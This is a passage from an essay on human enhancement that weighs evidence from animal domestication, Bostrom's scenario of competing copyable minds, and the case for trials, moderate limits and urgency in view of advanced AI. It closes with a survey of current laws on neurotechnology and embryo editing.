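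Harari's claim is about abilities, and the evidence on those is worse for him. Domestic guinea pigs have brains 13% smaller than those of wild cavies, their close relatives. In *Wild genius*, Lewejohann, Pickel and colleagues (2010) put 28 guinea pigs and 26 cavies one at a time into a pool with a platform hidden just under the water. Over ten trials, both kinds learned to find it. The cavies swam faster, but the guinea pigs took shorter routes. When the researchers removed the platform, only the guinea pigs spent significantly more time than expected by chance in the quarter of the pool where it had been.

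The pool may favour tame animals, because wild ones find laboratories more stressful. *Volumes of brain structures in captive wild-type and laboratory rats* reports that laboratory rats may also beat wild rats at spatial learning, but that wild animals do better at some more complicated tasks. *Domestication affects the structure, development and stability of biobehavioural profiles* reports that domestication made aggression rarer and friendliness more common in guinea pigs, without adding or removing any kind of behaviour. Whether this change of temperament is a downgrade depends on whether one judges it by the farmer's interests or the animal's.

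The findings that most support Harari's argument come from red junglefowl, the wild ancestors of chickens. Experimenters bred some birds for low fear of humans and others for high fear, and kept an unselected line for comparison. *Brain size is reduced by selection for tameness in Red Junglefowl* found that within a few generations the size of the brain and other organs had also changed, though nobody had selected for that. A related experiment, *Selection for reduced fear in red junglefowl changes brain composition*, found an effect on the birds' memory of frightening events. Selecting for one mental trait had altered others, as Harari's argument requires. Researchers dispute how far selection for tameness explains the traits that domestic animals share. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* argues that those traits have another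 cause.

Escaped animals give a rough idea of whether such changes can be undone. Pohle, Zalewski and colleagues (2023) report in *Domestication effect of reduced brain size is reverted when mink become feral* that feral mink have regained the brain size of wild mink, but feral pigs have not regained that of wild boars.

Some researchers think humans domesticated themselves by favouring less aggressive companions. *One Health, Two Species* says human brain volume has fallen by 10–15% over the past 30,000 years, with the greatest reduction in the limbic system, which is involved in fear and aggression. *Body Cognition and Self-Domestication in Human Evolution* questions this evidence because human bodies shrank too, so brains appear to have grown relative to body size, and because fossils do not show the limbic structures directly. Even if our ancestors did lose brain volume, their descendants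 still invented writing and mathematics.

Farmers also decide which animals breed, generation after generation, and no employer has that power over workers. A company that wanted a docile workforce could hire docile people, or perhaps drug its workers, but workers can resign and vote. The comparison with farm animals fits best where people could do neither, as with conscripts in a dictatorship's army.

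### Competition with nobody in charge

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom describes a similar loss that could happen without a farmer. He imagines a future in which minds run as software and can copy themselves. Some spend part of their time on play, love, art and conversation, and others only work. The workers earn more and can afford more copies, so they gradually replace the others, even if every mind at the start would have hated that outcome.

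A slightly faster growth rate is enough for a rare kind of mind to become common. Suppose that one mind in a thousand does nothing but work, and that the number of such minds grows by 3% a year while the number of others grows by 2%. The workers will make up half the population after about 700 years. If these were software minds that multiplied at those rates every day, they would reach half in less than two years.

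Bostrom also describes a worse version, in which minds replace their own parts with whatever standard module does each job most efficiently. If none of the jobs needs consciousness, the process could end with a productive economy in which nobody feels anything.

Bostrom argues that many forms of play and art may have evolved as displays, so the fact that they evolved does not show that they will always be useful. A person who can spare the energy to dance well shows that he is healthy, but minds that could inspect one another's code would not need such a signal. Bostrom's remedy is a "singleton", a single authority at the top of the world order, such as a democratic world government, which could tax the pure workers and subsidise everyone else. Without worldwide coordination, any country that did this would fall behind. But a world authority with a mistaken idea of what makes life worthwhile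 would impose it on everyone, and no other society would be left to reveal the error.

The argument is strongest for minds that can be copied. It is weaker for humans, who take decades to raise a new generation and do not have noticeably more children if they work all the time. But humans already face a milder form of the problem. A student might take stimulants only because her classmates do, and if they all take them, none of them improves their class rank.

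### Study first

Harari proposes that for every dollar and every minute people invest in improving AI, they invest another in exploring and developing human consciousness. This divides resources but doesn't set how much knowledge would be enough to begin altering minds. The research could also backfire, since advertisers and armies could use a better understanding of the mind. And people would have to change a mind to learn some of what they need to know about the result.

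A trial is the practical form of his advice, and simple arithmetic shows when it helps. Suppose an enhancement gains a person 10 units of well-being with probability 0.9 and loses her 200 with probability 0.1. Its expected value is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11,

so she should refuse it, although it would probably do her good. Now suppose a short trial costs 1 unit and reveals every harmful case in time to stop. She keeps the chance of the gain and avoids the loss, so the expected value is 9 − 1 = +8. If the trial detects only half of the harmful cases, the expected value is 9 − 10 − 1 = −2, and she should still refuse. In general, a trial that detects a share *s* of the harmful cases gives

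20*s* − 12,

which is above zero only if *s* is more than 60%.

The benefit of caution therefore depends on knowing which harms to look for. If the enhancement reduces compassion and the trial tests only memory and attention, *s* may be close to zero however many people take part. *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism* (Lyreskog and McKeown, 2022) gives an example of information that doesn't help. A game-show contestant has to choose between two closed boxes, one of which contains much more money. She learns that one box is orange and fluffy and makes a vague noise, while the other is purple and shiny and makes a loud noise. None of this gives her a reason to prefer either box.

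Lyreskog and McKeown use Paul's work to argue that some enhancements would leave everyone in the contestant's position. A trial can't fully solve that problem, but it can rule out the harms that someone has thought to measure.

### Staying near the human range

Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to levels within or close to what is now possible for humans, but rejects radical enhancement, which greatly exceeds those levels. Blackford explains that Agar's benchmarks include Albert Einstein's intellect and Usain Bolt's sprinting. A drug that let someone run 100 metres in 9.2 seconds would be a borderline case, while one that let her run as fast as a cheetah would be radical enhancement.

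*Weak transhumanism* (Brennan, 2023) sets out Agar's reasons. A radically enhanced person might find her earlier life so boring and irrelevant that she would stop caring about it and begin to forget it, which Agar thinks would threaten her identity. Enhanced people might also acquire a higher moral status than everyone else, and could then treat ordinary humans as humans now treat laboratory animals. Science would lose much of its meaning for ordinary scientists if they had to accept explanations that only enhanced colleagues could follow.

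Brennan accepts these worries but thinks they apply only to sudden change. If a society made a moderate enhancement, waited until it had become normal and then made another, its descendants could eventually reach a level we would call radical without anyone having gone through a radical change. To keep each person's change moderate, Brennan would measure it against that person's own abilities from age two onwards, and would make some enhancements before birth or in early childhood.

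That last condition satisfies the rule too easily. A child whose parents had altered her enormously before birth would show no change from her baseline at age two. She would be spared the shock of losing an earlier self, but only because she never had one, and she would have had no say in the changes. Gradual change over generations also lets a loss go unnoticed if nobody alive remembers what people were like before.

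Agar's limit does keep people within or close to the range where scientists have data, an advantage he doesn't need philosophy to defend. But it doesn't protect them from side effects within that range, such as those of stimulants and brain electrodes.

### Testing for a bias towards the present

It would be a remarkable coincidence if people happened to have the right amount of intelligence. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord based a test on this idea in "The Reversal Test" (2006). Someone who believes that raising a trait would be bad overall is asked whether lowering it would be bad too. If they say yes, they must explain why the present level is best. If they can't, they may be biased towards the status quo.

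There is sometimes a good explanation for why changing a trait in either direction would make things worse. Human chemistry works best at about 37°C, so raising or lowering the average body temperature would be harmful. Bostrom and Ord consider several explanations of this kind for intelligence. Evolution may have found the best level, the change itself may have drawbacks, or the risks may be too great. The first explanation is doubtful, because human brains evolved in conditions so different from today's.

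They add a second thought experiment to set aside the drawbacks of change itself. A poison gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage, so everyone takes it. Years later the poison begins to disappear, and people are about to become cleverer than they have ever been. Hardly anyone would want to put the poison back. If the higher level is good when people reach it this way, it is hard to see why reaching it directly would be bad.

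This is a strong argument that somewhat higher intelligence would be good in itself. It doesn't show that any particular method is wise, because the therapy in the story is assumed to be safe, which is what Harari doubts. He can pass the test by pointing to risk. In the worked example, the enhancement had an expected value of −11 even though nine people out of ten were better off, and a random change in the opposite direction might be just as bad. Agar has a harder time with the test because he has to explain why the limit should lie near the top of the present human range. He answers that people value achievements they can understand and imagine taking part in, which is why the limit depends on what humans are like now.

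### The case for hurrying

Some writers argue that there isn't time for long trials, because humans are not yet clever or wise enough to control the technology they are building. Lyreskog and McKeown say enhancement is commonly defended this way, as necessary for humanity's future. When the technology is AI, the worry is that machines more capable than people will arrive before anyone knows how to make them safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide halt to the development of superhuman AI, see much smarter humans as one of the few hopes for eventually building it safely.

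The main risk of this plan, which Bostrom discusses in *Superintelligence* (2014), is that smarter people would also build dangerous AI sooner. Suppose that building it will take eight more years and learning to control it will take ten. If enhanced researchers do both twice as fast, the AI still arrives before they can control it, by one year instead of two. Bostrom nevertheless thinks enhancement would help on balance, because controlling such an AI may have to work the first time and so depends on foresight, which clever people have more of. Much other progress comes from trial and error, which takes time however clever people are.

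The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu worry that cognitive enhancement would increase the number of people who know enough to kill a great many others, since a single malicious person with that knowledge could do so. Brennan notes that they reject cognitive enhancement for now and call for research into moral enhancement. But a drug that made people kinder would also need trials, and kindness is harder to measure than memory.

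A child from an embryo chosen in late 2026 would turn twenty in 2047, so any plan that relies on embryos makes sense only if AI develops slowly or governments hold it back, as Yudkowsky and Soares want. Drugs and implants for adults would be quicker, but nobody has shown that they produce large gains in healthy people.

The trial example also shows how much urgency is needed to justify skipping the tests. If acting at once brings an extra benefit of *U*, going ahead without a trial is worth *U* − 11. This beats the perfect trial, worth 8, only if *U* is above 19. If the only available trial misses half of the harmful cases, waiting for it has no value, and going ahead is better than refusing as soon as *U* is above 11. Urgency is therefore a more convincing argument for skipping tests when the tests are poor, which gives people who want to hurry a reason to invest in better ones.

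### What the law requires

Most existing rules restrict which methods people may use, or protect their data. Few ask whether a method changes anything besides its target.

| Rule | Status | Attention to other traits |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation on neurotechnology, 2025 | worldwide, not binding | cannot require any |
| EU rules on non-medical brain stimulation, 2022 | binding on manufacturers | must consider cognitive trade-offs |
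| UK licensing of embryo tests | binding on clinics | limits tests to serious conditions |
| US federal law on embryo scores | no limit on which traits companies may score | none |
| Bans on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | binding in many countries | does not arise while the ban holds |

UNESCO's member states adopted the recommendation in November 2025. It calls for the protection of mental privacy and freedom of thought, advises against non-medical use of neurotechnology on children, and warns employers against using it to monitor workers. Governments still have to turn its advice into law. In the United States, Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to data from the nervous system in 2024. Such laws would stop a company from selling a recording of someone's brain activity, but they don't require the company to find out whether its headset has made that person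 more impulsive.

The European Union's rules come closest to what is needed, given the evidence on trade-offs. They cover devices with no medical purpose that send current or magnetic fields through the skull, as Sally Adee's helmet did. Manufacturers have to analyse the risk of psychological harm and of cognitive side effects over the short, medium and long term. The rules mention compensatory trade-offs, such as a decline in brain regions that the device does not stimulate. But they don't apply to pills, and they don't list the abilities that manufacturers must test, so a company could overlook compassion and still comply.

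In Britain, clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the fertility regulator has approved, so they can't offer scores for intelligence. *The Guardian* reported in December 2025 that some patients were getting around this limit by asking for their embryos' raw genetic data and sending it to an American company. No rule requires that company to track how the children turn out.

Editing embryos is more tightly controlled. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none that expressly permitted it. The US Congress has repeatedly barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of this, and China made the practice a crime after the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. In May 2025 several professional societies for gene and cell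 therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium.

He Jiankui's experiment shows why follow-up should cover more than the intended effect. He tried to make twin girls resistant to HIV by disabling a gene called *CCR5*. Two years earlier, other researchers had reported that mice with less *CCR5* activity learned and remembered better. The edit could therefore also have altered the twins' memory, and a doctor who tested only their resistance to HIV would miss that change.

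Mitochondrial donation, which Britain legalised in 2015, is a better model. The procedure replaces faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, and a daughter can pass the new ones on to her own children. The Newcastle clinic that performs it also offers to check the general development of children born through the procedure in their early years. Parents can decline, and the checks can't show what a child will be like at thirty, but they do look for problems beyond the disease the procedure is meant to prevent.
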